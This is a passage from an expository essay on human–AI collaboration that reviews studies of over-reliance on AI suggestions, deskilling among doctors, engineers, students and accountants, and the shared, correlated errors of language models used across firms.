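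Trained experts are also prone to accepting wrong suggestions. Qi and Wang (2026), in *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration*, cite a 2023 study by Bernstein and colleagues in which wrong AI outputs led radiologists to miss diagnoses they would otherwise have got right. Qi and Wang also cite an experiment that Dell'Acqua and colleagues first reported in 2023. Management consultants who used GPT-4 did better on many tasks but worse on one that the researchers had chosen because the model handled it badly. Newer models could probably do that task, but the risk remains wherever workers can't tell which tasks the tool handles badly.

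Workers accept wrong suggestions partly because agreeing usually takes one click, while rejecting a suggestion means finding a better answer. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) tested how much this extra effort matters with 2,784 online workers. Each worker looked at ten tables from company reports, each shown with a greenhouse gas emissions figure supposedly from an AI, and decided whether the figure was correct. The researchers had written all the figures and planted errors in some of them. Half of the workers only had to mark a wrong figure as incorrect, and the other half also had to type in the right one.

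Workers who had to supply the right figure rejected fewer suggestions. They accepted more wrong figures, as the researchers expected, but also rejected fewer correct ones. Their overall accuracy was 68%, compared with 66% for the others, but the difference disappeared when the researchers adjusted for workers' characteristics and time spent.

Beck and colleagues take this as a reason not to make corrections laborious, and suggest that one group could spot errors while another fixes them. That is reasonable if missed errors are especially harmful. But the extra typing didn't reduce accuracy, and it may have stopped some people from rejecting figures on a vague suspicion. The value of requiring a typed correction also depends on how often the tool is wrong. Four of the seven figures that counted towards the score were wrong, a far higher share than in most real work. With a more accurate tool,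 people would have fewer errors to miss and more correct suggestions to wrongly reject, so a rule that discourages careless rejections might do more good.

### Some mistakes are much harder to spot

The kind of error affected whether workers caught it far more than having to type a correction did. Workers caught 82% of errors that looked like typing mistakes, such as two swapped digits, and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or the wrong category of emissions. They caught only 31% of errors that they needed to understand the reporting rules to see. In one table the suggested figure was correct, but only 21% of workers accepted it, because they needed to know two ways of counting emissions from purchased electricity to see why it was right.

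Many workers probably tried to check the figures but did not know how. They spent about as long on wrong figures (54 seconds on average) as on right ones (55 seconds), and a bonus for the most accurate tenth made no difference, so the problem was not laziness. The instructions stated the rules, but people new to them could easily misapply them.

The experiment had no group that worked without suggestions, so it can't show how many of these mistakes the suggestions caused. Someone who doesn't understand the rules might have chosen the same wrong figure without a suggestion.

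About 1,200 of the workers had answered questions about their attitudes to AI a week earlier. The more sceptical workers caught more errors and were more accurate overall, even though they rejected more correct figures. Beck and colleagues suggest choosing reviewers with a range of attitudes. But the experiment favoured sceptics because four of the seven figures were wrong. Rejecting every figure would have scored 57%, and accepting every figure 43%. If the tool had been right 95% of the time, accepting everything would have scored 95%, and the sceptics might well have been less accurate than the other workers.

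They also note that several earlier studies judged this kind of work by how often reviewers agreed, which is a poor measure of quality once the reviewers have all seen the same suggestion.

### Do better tools solve the problem?

A more accurate tool does less harm when people trust it too much, but it can still lead to more wrong answers if workers check it less. The share of mistakes that get through is the tool's error rate multiplied by the share of its mistakes that workers miss. Suppose a tool is wrong on 15% of cases and workers miss a fifth of those mistakes, so 3% of the final answers are wrong. If a new tool is wrong on only 5% of cases and workers check just as well, 1% of the final answers are wrong. If they stop checking, 5% are wrong. The error rate stays at 3% if they miss 60% of the new tool's mistakes.

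Qi and Wang model this idea mathematically. A worker divides limited time among projects. Spending more time on one project makes it more likely to succeed but leaves less time for others. As the AI improves, the worker can sensibly spend less time on each project and take on more of them. If the worker judges the AI correctly, better AI always improves the total result.

A worker who overestimates the AI cuts their own effort too far, and over some range a better AI can make the total result worse. Underestimating the AI is safer because the result still improves as the AI does, only more slowly. The model shows that a better AI could worsen the result but does not measure how often this happens, which depends largely on whether people overestimate their tools.

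Qi and Wang cite an experiment by the research organisation METR, in which experienced software developers expected AI to make them more than 20% faster. They took 19% longer with it, and afterwards still believed it had saved them time. The experiment used tools from early 2025, and newer ones are far more capable, so the slowdown is weak evidence about current software. The developers' misjudgment is more relevant, because they had just done the work themselves and still mistook a slowdown for a speedup.

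Almog's freelancers made the opposite mistake and relied on the AI too little. Their own first answers were right 55% of the time, and they knew the AI's accuracy. Yet even when nobody could see whether they switched, they adopted only 64% of the recommendations that differed from their own answers. Evidently, knowing a tool's reputation, or even its accuracy, doesn't ensure that people give its advice the right weight.

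Workers may also check less even when they haven't misjudged anything. Bastani and Cachon, whose model Qi and Wang describe, argue that more reliable AI can make it harder to reward people for staying alert. If the tool is wrong once in 20 cases, a manager can soon tell a careful reviewer from one who accepts everything, but if it is wrong once in 2,000, the two may look the same for months.

There is less direct evidence that checking declines as tools improve. In Beck and colleagues' experiment, the first three suggestions were either all correct or all wrong. People who saw three correct ones did not miss more errors later, as they would have if early success had made them complacent. But three examples may be too few to build trust, and the task was short. In customer support, workers followed more of the tool's suggestions as the months passed, though this may be because they learned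 when it was useful.

As a tool improves, reviewers may catch a smaller share of its mistakes even if they try just as hard, because the mistakes that remain may be harder to spot. Suppose a tool makes ten typing mistakes and ten mistakes about the reporting rules in every thousand figures. At the rates Beck and colleagues measured, reviewers would miss about two of the typing mistakes and seven of the mistakes about the rules. If a new version makes no typing mistakes, its errors fall by half, but the number reviewers miss falls only from about nine to seven.

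This may help explain why people in Merali's experiment produced no better work with newer models. Qi and Wang suggest either teaching workers how good the AI is or charging them for part of its cost so that they use it on fewer projects and take more care with each. In their model, correcting an overestimate is especially valuable. Correcting an underestimate can reduce the firm's profit, because workers who trust the AI too little take extra care and take on fewer projects, which reduces what the firm spends on AI.

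### Would a second AI help?

A firm could also show workers advice from several AIs, in the hope that one will expose another's mistakes. *More Isn't Always Better* (Tsuchiya and Baba, 2026) tested this with 260 people in Japan. Each person read 50 short profiles and predicted one of three things: whether someone earned more than $50,000, whether a defendant would reoffend within two years, or whether someone at a speed-dating event wanted to see a partner again. For each profile, they gave a first answer, saw advice from one, three or five AIs, and then gave a final answer. Each AI was a simple prediction model that was right 70% of the time, and GPT-4o wrote an explanation to go with its advice.

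In the income task, people were right 70.6% of the time with one AI and 73.7% with three. In the dating task, the typical score rose from 64% to 68%. Three AIs made no clear difference to predictions of reoffending, and five AIs did not clearly beat one in any task.

Comparing cases where all three AIs gave the same answer with cases where one gave a different one is more revealing. The table covers only cases where the person's first answer differed from the majority's.

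| Task | Switched when the majority was right (unanimous, then split) | Switched when the majority was wrong (unanimous, then split) |
|---|---|---|
| Income | 90%, then 46% | 79%, then 40% |
| Reoffending | 54%, then 31% | 58%, then 25% |
| Dating | 59%, then 37% | 68%, then 35% |

Tsuchiya and Baba conclude that unanimity leads people to rely too much on the AIs and that a single dissenter reduces the pressure to conform. The table supports this, since people gave up a correct answer about twice as often when the AIs were unanimous. But dissent also made people reject correct advice much more often. In the income task, it cut acceptance of both correct and wrong advice by about half, so people became more stubborn without getting better at telling the two apart. In the other two tasks, it reduced acceptance of wrong advice somewhat more than acceptance of correct advice.

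Following a unanimous panel is partly sensible, because AIs that agree are more often right. When people disagreed with a unanimous panel, their final answers were correct 53% to 57% of the time, depending on the task, compared with 47% to 51% when they disagreed with a split panel. The difference was statistically significant only for the income task, but it gives no reason to think that adding a dissenter improves decisions overall.

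The AIs in this experiment were also more varied than a firm could expect its own to be, because the researchers picked models that were equally accurate but often gave different answers. Commercial language models that learned from similar text may make the same mistakes more often. If they do, their unanimous advice would be just as persuasive but less reliable.

### Showing uncertainty

Disagreement among several AIs can be a sign to the worker that a suggestion is doubtful. With five AIs, people's answers improved in every task when four agreed, but not when the vote was three to two. Some participants said that disagreement confused them. Confusion isn't necessarily harmful if it makes people hesitate over doubtful suggestions, but these participants had no better way to settle the question. Such a warning is more useful if the worker can order another test or ask a colleague, for example.

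Virginia's form gives judges little information. Its front page shows only whether the defendant qualifies for an alternative. Judges can find the exact score if they look further, but it only ranks defendants and doesn't show how likely they are to reoffend. Judges therefore can't easily tell a clear recommendation from a marginal one, or weigh the risk against other considerations.

### Asking for an answer first

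An employer can also make workers commit to an answer before they see the tool's suggestion. Workers then have to think about the case, and the employer gets a record of what they would have done alone. The employer can then measure how often workers change a wrong answer to a right one after seeing the suggestion, and how often they do the reverse.

The people in Almog's and in Tsuchiya and Baba's experiments all answered before seeing the AI's suggestion, so neither experiment shows how much difference answering first makes. They do show that people who answer first can still accept wrong suggestions. In the income task, people who had already given a correct answer abandoned it 79% of the time when three AIs unanimously disagreed. Ponsiglione's prostate readers also answered first, but they rarely changed a score. Expertise may explain this difference, since the readers were trained and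 the crowd workers were guessing about strangers.

Almog's workers took about 21 seconds to choose a first answer, and another ten to reconsider when the AI disagreed. Over 50 photographs, that comes to about 18 minutes of answering and four of reconsidering. On average, their final answers were still less accurate than the AI's, though about a quarter of the workers whose switching was private beat it. The extra time is worthwhile only when workers know things the AI doesn't and can recognise when that knowledge matters.

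### Withholding weak suggestions

The software company's support tool gave no suggestion when it had too little training data, and other tools could do the same when their confidence is low. None of these experiments measured the effect of withholding suggestions, but an employer might use the earlier arithmetic for Joel (right 70% of the time alone) and Marta (95%) to decide when to withhold them.

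Joel and Marta both accept 40% of misleading suggestions and 60% of helpful ones. At those rates, a suggestion helps on average if the tool's odds of being right are more than two-thirds of the worker's own odds. The tool must therefore be at least 61% likely to be right to help Joel, and at least 93% likely to help Marta, who is right more often on her own. If the employer hides every suggestion below 61%, Marta will still see many that make her answers worse. If it hides everything below 93%, Joel will lose many that would have helped him.

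These thresholds assume that the tool can estimate its accuracy on each case, and that Marta and Joel find the cases that are difficult for the tool no harder than any others. If a case is hard for everyone, Marta is less likely to get it right on her own, so even an uncertain suggestion may be worth showing her.

The employer could instead set a separate threshold for each worker. That would probably prevent more errors than any single threshold, but Marta and Joel would no longer see the same suggestions, and their answers would become less alike.

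## What workers can do when the tool is taken away

In the examples so far, Joel is right 70% of the time on his own and Marta 95%, and these rates never change. Months of work with a suggestion tool could change both. Joel may learn from good suggestions, Marta may forget things she no longer has to remember, and a new colleague may never learn them.

A manager can't tell which of these outcomes has occurred by looking at work done with the tool, because a right answer may come from the worker or from the suggestion. The manager needs to know the worker's *unassisted performance*, which is how well they do the task without the tool. The invented figures below show what to compare.

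| What happens | Accuracy alone at the start | Alone after a year with the tool | Alone after a year without the tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning from suggestions | 70% | 85% | 80% |
| De-skilling (losing a skill once held) | 95% | 88% | 95% |
| Never acquiring a skill | 70% | 72% | 80% |

The worker in the bottom row improved by two points, but this doesn't show that the tool helped them learn, because similar workers who never had it improved by ten.

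### Experienced doctors after three months with AI

In a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. A common measure of the doctor's skill is the detection rate, the share of examinations in which they find at least one adenoma.

At the end of 2021, four Polish centres installed software that marks suspected growths on the screen during colonoscopies. As part of a trial, they used it on some days and not on others. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared examinations done without AI in roughly the three months before the software arrived and the three months after. The 19 doctors, who had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, found growths in 28.4% of 795 examinations before and 22.4% of 648 after. The plausible range for the fall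 is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, and adjusting for patients' age and sex barely changed the result.

If the software caused this, it did so quickly. The analysis includes only about 39 AI-assisted examinations per doctor, although the doctors did others while getting used to the system. Doctors with an average of 28 years' experience are unlikely to forget what an adenoma looks like in that time. Budzyń and colleagues suggest instead that doctors who get used to AI become less motivated and less focused without it. They cite an experiment in which doctors' eyes moved less during colonoscopies with AI. A lapse of attention might be easier to reverse than a loss of knowledge, but their study was too short to test this.

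The patients may also have changed. On 1 January 2022, Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme, and the centres used the freed capacity to see more people from their waiting lists. Diagnostic examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. Patients from the waiting lists may have had fewer adenomas, and the researchers don't know why doctors had referred more than a third of the patients.

When doctors used AI, they found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, down from the 28.4% they had managed alone a few months earlier. In a randomised trial that Budzyń and colleagues cite, the same software raised detection by about 20% in relative terms, so with similar patients and undiminished skill, the doctors should have reached about 34% with AI. Either they had become so much worse that the software couldn't make up for it, or the later patients had fewer adenomas. If the later patients had fewer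 adenomas, a 20% benefit from the software would imply a rate of about 21% without it. That is close to the actual 22.4%, so the doctors may not have lost any skill.

Budzyń and colleagues read the same figures differently. They suspect that earlier trials exaggerated the benefit of AI because the doctors taking part had become worse at working without it. Their theory fits the many observational studies that have found no benefit from AI in colonoscopy.

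Regression to the mean may explain part of the pattern but not all of it. Detection rates fell by 8.4 and 12.1 points at the two centres where they were highest at the start, and by only 0.8 and 3.8 points at the other two, as calculated from the published counts. If the best centres had started high only by chance, the weakest should have improved.

The study also found no change in the detection of advanced adenomas, the kind most likely to become cancer, but these were too rare for it to rule out a decline.

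In a letter with the same title as the study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argue that the doctors may have reallocated their skill instead of losing it. A doctor who trusts the software to spot growths may concentrate on exposing every part of the bowel, for example. This is plausible, but the study had no data on it. In their reply, Budzyń and colleagues call their work "hypothesis-generating" and ask for better trials. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, also warned against blaming AI alone in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025). In June 2026, Yuichi Mori, one of the study's authors, was still saying that more studies were needed to confirm the effect, according to Lenharo (2026), in *Is AI ruining our skills?*

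### Engineers who finished the task but learned less

The evidence that AI can stop people from acquiring a skill is stronger. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) describes a randomised trial at Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude. The 52 participants were mostly junior software engineers who knew Python but not Trio, a Python library for programs that do several things at once. They had 35 minutes to build two features with Trio. Half had an AI assistant that could see their code and write the whole solution if asked. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

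The engineers with AI averaged 50% on the quiz and the others 67%. The gap is 17 percentage points, which makes the AI group's score about a quarter lower, not 17% lower as Anthropic describes it. The gap was widest on questions about finding and diagnosing errors in code, the skill needed to check an AI's work. Those with AI finished the coding task about two minutes sooner, but that difference could be due to chance. Some of them spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the assistant.

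The researchers watched the screen recordings and sorted participants by how they had used the AI.

| How they used the AI | People | Quiz score | Minutes on the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Let it write all the code | 4 | 39% | 19.5 |
| Began with a question or two, then let it write all the code | 4 | 35% | 22 |
| Relied on it to fix or check their code | 4 | 24% | 31 |
| Let it write code, then asked about the code | 2 | 86% | 24 |
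| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% | 24 |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 65% | 22 |

The 12 people in the last three rows averaged about 69%, roughly the same as engineers without AI. The 12 in the first three rows averaged about 33%. The score of 86% comes from two people. Participants chose their own approach, so these results don't show that asking for explanations protects learning. The better engineers may have asked better questions.

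Anthropic thinks that engineers without AI learned more because they ran into more errors and had to fix them. That is a reasonable guess, but the trial didn't test it. The quiz came minutes after the task, so it didn't measure what the engineers would remember a month later.

### School students with answers or with hints

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports a larger experiment, in which the researchers controlled what kind of help nearly a thousand students at a Turkish high school got. *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning* (Dolan, 2026) describes the procedure. In each of four 90-minute sessions, a teacher explained a topic, and the students practised, then took an exam on similar problems without any help. One group practised with only their notes and textbook. A second group also had a chatbot based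 on GPT-4 that worked much like ordinary ChatGPT, and a third had a version that gave hints instead of answers.

Students with the ordinary chatbot scored 48% higher in practice than those without AI, but 17% lower in the exam. Those with the hint-giving tutor scored 127% higher in practice and about the same in the exam. A school that looked only at practice scores would have judged both tools a success. Students who used the ordinary chatbot also misjudged its effect, because they thought they had learned as much as everyone else.

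Most students with the ordinary chatbot just asked for the answer. The chatbot was right only 51% of the time, whereas the researchers had given the tutor the correct solutions. The tools therefore differed in accuracy as well as in how much work they left to the student, and some of the harm may have come from copying wrong answers. Today's models would make far fewer mistakes in school mathematics. But an earlier version of the paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, suggests that students did worse alone when they had successfully used the chatbot as a crutch. If so, a more accurate chatbot could do just as much harm.

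The guided tutor prevented the loss but did not measurably improve what students could do alone. This result shows that a tool can greatly raise assisted performance without making anyone more skilled.

### Accountants who lost their software

At a Finnish accounting firm, skill erosion came to light only because managers removed a software system. *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2023) draws on 25 interviews with 16 people about the software, which handled fixed assets such as buildings and machinery. Companies spread the cost of these assets over several years. In Finland, the amounts in a company's accounts can differ from those for the tax office, and the accountant has to track the difference each year.

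From 2008, accountants entered an asset's price and a calculation method, and the software automatically produced a finished report that matched the tax form. The software was rule-based, not a language model, and it did more of the work than most suggestion tools do. But the accountants were still legally responsible for the reports and were supposed to check them.

Over seven years the accountants largely stopped checking the software's work. It made no errors they could see, and the tax office asked fewer questions. When the tax office did ask, one accountant copied the software's prepared explanation into the reply. The software could explain its calculations, but hardly anyone used this feature. Accountants stopped paying attention in training on new tax rules because they knew the software would handle the changes.

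In 2015 the firm replaced the software with a general accounting system that lacked these functions. Months later, clients and the tax office noticed that balance sheets didn't add up. Nobody had recorded the yearly differences, because some accountants hadn't known that the old software did this. The firm had to call in consultants from the old software's supplier.

*Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2018), an earlier account of the same case, distinguishes between two of the accountants. One had forgotten how to do the work by hand, and the other had never done it without the software. The two cases would have looked identical to their manager, but the first accountant needed a refresher and the second needed training from the beginning.

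The case shows that skill can erode unnoticed for years, but not how often this happens. Penttinen told Aalto University that the team came across it by chance, when an interviewee mentioned it. Only three interviewees had used both systems, and nobody had measured the accountants' skills before the software arrived. Poor planning also caused some of the trouble, because managers removed a system without finding out everything it did.

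### When people keep what they learned

Other workers seem to have learned from their tools. Support workers who had used theirs for three months stayed faster during outages, and clinicians at Penda Health triggered fewer red alerts as the weeks passed.

A randomised experiment published in July 2026 points to the same conclusion. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), Contractor and Reyes let some students use AI while they studied, then tested everyone without it. Studying without AI raised scores by about one standard deviation, and access to AI added roughly a quarter of that gain. A smaller benefit remained a week later. Students who had studied with AI were more likely to break the rules in the first test. When the researchers excluded the rule-breakers, the benefit remained, but it was as low as 0.15 standard deviations by one measure.

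According to *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026), a review of this research, the gains went mainly to students who asked the AI to explain things. Those who had it write text for them lost their advantage once the AI was taken away. The review also describes trials by Liu and colleagues with 1,222 people, in which AI improved immediate results but worsened later work done without it. The harm was greatest among people who asked for solutions instead of hints.

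These findings fit the pattern among Anthropic's engineers and have the same weakness. The researchers decided at random who could use AI but let people use it as they liked, so those who asked for explanations may already have been keener to learn.

### What might explain the difference

The best-supported explanation is the effort people make before they see an answer. Bastani and colleagues assigned hints or answers at random, although the difference in accuracy makes their comparison harder to interpret. *AI Cosmos* (October 2026) describes a trial in which 54 people learned to solve programming problems with one of three AI systems. Those with a specially designed tutor improved more on an independent quiz than those with a plain chatbot, whether they started with little knowledge or a lot. However, the tutor's makers ran the trial, and because no group studied without AI, it didn't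 test whether the tutor was better than ordinary practice.

In customer support, the workers who stayed faster during outages were those who had followed the tool's suggestions most closely. This is hard to explain if copying answers always prevents learning.

Feedback might explain the exception. Support workers soon see how customers react to a suggested reply, but an endoscopist who misses a growth usually hears nothing about it. The Finnish accountants used to learn from the tax office's questions, but the software eliminated most of those questions. Tsipursky (2026), in *When AI Builds Skill, and When It Erodes It*, makes a similar comparison between the support workers and the Turkish students, and rightly calls it a hypothesis. None of these experiments gave people the same AI and varied only the feedback.

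Prior skill must matter in one way, because a beginner has no skill to lose, but the evidence on its other effects conflicts. New support workers learned a lot and kept some of it, but engineers who were new to Trio learned less with AI. *AI Meets the Classroom* (Lehmann, 2024) reports that language models widened the gap between students with low and high prior knowledge, whereas in customer support AI usually narrowed the gap in performance. One possible reason is that students who already know the basics ask more useful questions.

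How much the length of use matters is mostly guesswork. The experiments lasted minutes or hours, the colonoscopy study covered a few months, and the accountants had relied on their software for years. *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*, a meta-analysis, found no significant difference between short and long interventions, but even a long university course is short compared with seven years at work. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) covers a longer period. It finds that newer groups of competitive programmers practise differently from older ones, in a way consistent with help from AI, but it can't show that AI caused the change.

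The findings may disagree partly because they measure different things. The outage results measured only speed, while Anthropic's quiz tested understanding. Someone who has picked up a few good phrases might work quickly during an outage but still do badly on a test of understanding.

Findings about learning also depend on whom researchers compare people with. In an August experiment reported in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people solved logic puzzles before, during and after a period in which some could pay for AI help. Unaided scores rose by 1.95 points among people who had no AI, 1.66 when help was expensive and 1.32 when it was cheap. Because all three groups improved, a simple before-and-after study would have found that people learned with AI. Those with cheap help seem to have learned about a third less than those with no AI, though the difference could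 well be due to chance.

### When a lost skill matters

Many skills are no longer worth keeping. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues give the example of changing gears by hand, which few drivers of automatic cars need to do. Work tools are less reliable than an automatic gearbox, so losing a skill can still matter when the tool fails, a case is unusual or someone has to check a suggestion.

Outages are the most visible problem but probably not the most harmful. Suppose Joel's accuracy alone falls from 70% to 60% after a year with the tool. If the tool is down 1% of the time, the decline lowers his overall accuracy by a tenth of a percentage point through outages. He also gets worse at the other 99% of his work, because he starts with the wrong answer more often and the tool's suggestions don't always lead him to correct it. Using the earlier figures for how often he accepts good and bad suggestions,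 his accuracy with the tool falls from 81.1% to 76.8%.

Joel is still better off than he was at 70% without the tool. In this model, his accuracy without the tool would have to fall to about 44% before using it left him worse off than he started. Some loss of skill can therefore be acceptable for a worker like him. Marta had already become less accurate with the tool, so any loss of skill makes things worse for her.

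The model leaves out the important possibility that people with less skill also become worse at recognising bad suggestions. The engineers' poor results on debugging questions are a reason to worry about this. The model also treats all cases as equally important. A tool trained on past cases tends to help least with rare ones, so a worker who has practised only with help may have to handle those cases without it.

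The Finnish firm's experience can support either view. For seven years it got correct reports with much less work, and it suffered only after it removed the software. One manager said that profit margins in accounting were so thin that automation was still the right choice. But the manager also thought that returning to manual work had restored the accountants' understanding and would make them more likely to notice software errors.

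### Practising without the tool

Van de Sande and colleagues recommend regular "AI-off" practice for doctors, either during normal work or in simulations. They also want hospitals to track performance with and without AI separately. In another letter in the same issue, Levartovsky and Kopylov propose similar sessions for trainees, who might otherwise learn to look for the software's marks instead of the growths themselves. These ideas are sensible, but neither letter reports a trial of them, and Mori told Lenharo that there was "no established solution" to de-skilling.

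The Polish study gives some reason to doubt that an occasional day without AI would preserve doctors' skills. After the software arrived, doctors still did 648 of their 1,382 diagnostic examinations without it. If they really did lose skill, working unassisted almost half the time didn't prevent it. Deliberate practice might still work if doctors find out what they missed.

Voluntary measures did little at the Finnish firm. It had made one accountant responsible for keeping up with the rules and teaching the others, but that accountant left soon after the firm dropped the software, taking much of the remaining knowledge. The others relearned the work by studying books, taking courses, rebuilding the old software's reports in spreadsheets and writing manuals for one another. Lost skill can come back, but these accountants had to recover it while clients were waiting for corrections.

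Tools that give hints have better evidence behind them, at least for students. In customer support, workers given only a hint would have to write the reply while the customer waits, and the firm would lose some of the speed it bought the tool for. An employer might accept this for new staff and show full suggestions to everyone else.

Practice without the tool has a drawback too. If Joel works without suggestions one day in ten, he gets about 70% of that day's tickets right instead of 81%. If his unaided accuracy would otherwise fall from 70% to 60%, the practice days improve his overall accuracy only if they prevent a little more than a third of that decline. If he practised on old tickets with known answers, his mistakes wouldn't affect customers, and he would see which tickets he got wrong.

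## Shared mistakes and lost variety across a whole workforce

A tool can improve every worker's answers and still leave the group worse off, as it did in the repair example when a firm averaged 25 estimates. This can also happen without averaging, because workers compete for the same applicants, take over one another's cases and learn from one another's solutions.

### Two firms that buy the same ranking

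In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) model two firms that each hire one person from the same pool. Each firm can use its own recruiter's ranking or a more accurate one from a vendor that gives everyone the same ranking. The firms then choose in random order, and each hires the highest-ranked applicant still available.

An invented example shows what can go wrong. Three people apply for a job, one outstanding and two equally ordinary. A recruiter ranks the outstanding applicant first 70% of the time and last otherwise. The vendor's ranking puts her first 85% of the time and last otherwise. All these errors are independent.

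| Who uses the vendor's ranking | Firm A's chance of hiring her | Firm B's chance of hiring her | Chance that either firm hires her |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither firm | 45.5% | 45.5% | 91% |
| Only Firm A | 55.25% | 40.25% | 95.5% |
| Both firms | 42.5% | 42.5% | 85% |

Firm A is more likely to hire the best applicant if it uses the vendor's ranking, whatever Firm B does. If B relies on its recruiter, using the ranking raises A's chance from 45.5% to 55.25%. If B already uses the ranking, A's chance rises from 40.25% to 42.5%. The same holds for B, so both firms adopt the ranking, and each ends up with a 42.5% chance, compared with 45.5% when neither used it. When two recruiters judge separately, one may notice the best applicant even if the other misses her, but if a shared ranking places her too low, both firms miss her.

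Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that a shared algorithm can lower the average quality of decisions even in ordinary times, when nothing has broken down, as in the example. This is separate from the common worry that a shared algorithm will fail badly when conditions change. Kleinberg and Raghavan add that a small, steady loss in quality might be hard to notice.

The losses they calculate are small. In one case with three applicants, the firms' hires were worth about 4% less in total than if both firms had used their own recruiters. In another, with three firms and four applicants, the average hire was worth 0.551 instead of 0.552. The result also depends on the kind of mistakes in the rankings. Under one standard model of ranking errors, sharing a ranking makes no difference, and under another, a firm can do better by using the same ranking as its rival.

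Kleinberg and Raghavan left open how large the loss could get. In *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture*, Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (2026) find that when firms choose their own sources of advice, their combined hires are worth at least half as much as under the best possible arrangement. They conclude that monoculture is "not that bad", though losing half, the worst case, would still be a lot. The guarantee requires, roughly, that every source is more likely than not to put any two applicants in the right order, and it weakens as sources violate that condition. A tool that consistently underrates one group of applicants could therefore cause a larger loss.

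The firms in the 2021 model hire whoever is at the top of their chosen ranking, whereas recruiters with a suggestion tool can overrule it. Suppose both recruiters see the vendor's ranking but follow it only as often as Joel follows his tool, accepting 60% of the suggestions that would correct them and 40% of those that would mislead them. One of the firms then hires the outstanding applicant 93.7% of the time, up from 91% without the tool. The paradox disappears because each recruiter still sometimes chooses her when someone else is at the top of the ranking.

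The same arithmetic applies to support workers when a customer calls back. If everyone on the desk is as good as Joel and has no tool, the first or second worker solves the problem 91% of the time. If they all copy a tool that is right 85% of the time, a second call with the same question leaves that rate at 85%. If they follow the tool at the same rates as Joel, two calls solve 93.7% of problems, but three calls solve 96.9%, slightly less than the 97.3% solved without the tool.

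### Do different models make different mistakes?

Firms could make shared mistakes somewhat less common by buying different tools, provided the tools fail on different cases. But tests suggest that language models often fail on the same cases.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong options at random. Models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often, and so did accurate models from different companies. An employer that chooses two of the best models may therefore get less variety than one that chooses two mediocre ones.

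Some of this overlap comes from the questions, since a tempting wrong option can mislead any model with incomplete knowledge. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of questions, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3%, less than the best single model's 90.5%. Weaker models may also have lowered the majority vote's accuracy.

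If N forecasters are equally accurate and the correlation between any two of their errors is ρ, they are equivalent to N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ) independent forecasters. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) measured a correlation of 0.68 between copies of the same model, so ten copies are equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters. The correlation between different models was 0.40, so ten different models are equivalent to about 2.2.

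Even these correlations can understate how often every model fails at once. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) gave mathematics problems to 67 models from 21 providers. All 67 failed on 17 of the problems, so no vote or choice among their answers could have got those right. That is 5.2% of the problems, more than twice the 2.3% predicted from the correlations between pairs of models. However, 17 is a small number, and an error in the answer key would look the same as a failure by every model.

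Choosing models from different families helps less than one might hope. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, asked how often two models accept the same false claim. If their error rates on false claims are p₁ and p₂,

share both accept = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

If two models each accept 20% of false claims and their errors have a correlation of 0.36, both accept 9.8% of false claims. Lowering the correlation to 0.26 reduces this share to 8.2%, while halving each model's error rate and leaving the correlation at 0.36 reduces it to 4.2%. In tests by Gorbett and colleagues, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another way of reading the models' internal signals, the share rose slightly.

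These studies test models without workers, so they show how often tools might mislead people in the same way, not how often people follow the tools' suggestions. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) looked for an effect on people at Metaculus, a website where volunteers forecast world events. The errors of three language models had a correlation of 0.77. This overstates how alike the models were, because the outcome affects every forecaster's error. If three people independently give an event a 50% chance and it happens, their errors are the same size.

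Spiro then looked at 179 questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Volunteers' forecasts moved towards the models' forecasts, but no more than their general movement towards the truth would explain. The test had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size it estimated, and it covered forecasts from only a few months after the release. Metaculus volunteers were also much more accurate than the models, so they had little reason to copy them.

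Even imperfect variety among hiring models can give more applicants a chance at an interview. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 firms that each used a randomly chosen language model to pick the top quarter of applicants for interviews. About 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere. If all the firms had used one ranking, 75% would have got none, and if they had chosen at random, almost everyone would have got at least one. Some of the 20% were presumably unsuitable, so that figure is not a count of mistakes.

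### Learning too quickly from a shared code

The ranking in Kleinberg and Raghavan's model never changes, but a vendor can retrain a company's tool on what workers do. *Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning* (March, 1991) is the classic analysis of this kind of two-way learning. March calls the search for new possibilities *exploration* and the use and refinement of existing knowledge *exploitation*.

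In his simulation, reality is a list of statements, each either true or false. The members of an organisation start with random beliefs about them. The organisation also has a "code", a set of official beliefs like a handbook. In every round, members adopt parts of the code, and the code changes to match the majority view among members whose beliefs are currently more accurate than the code.

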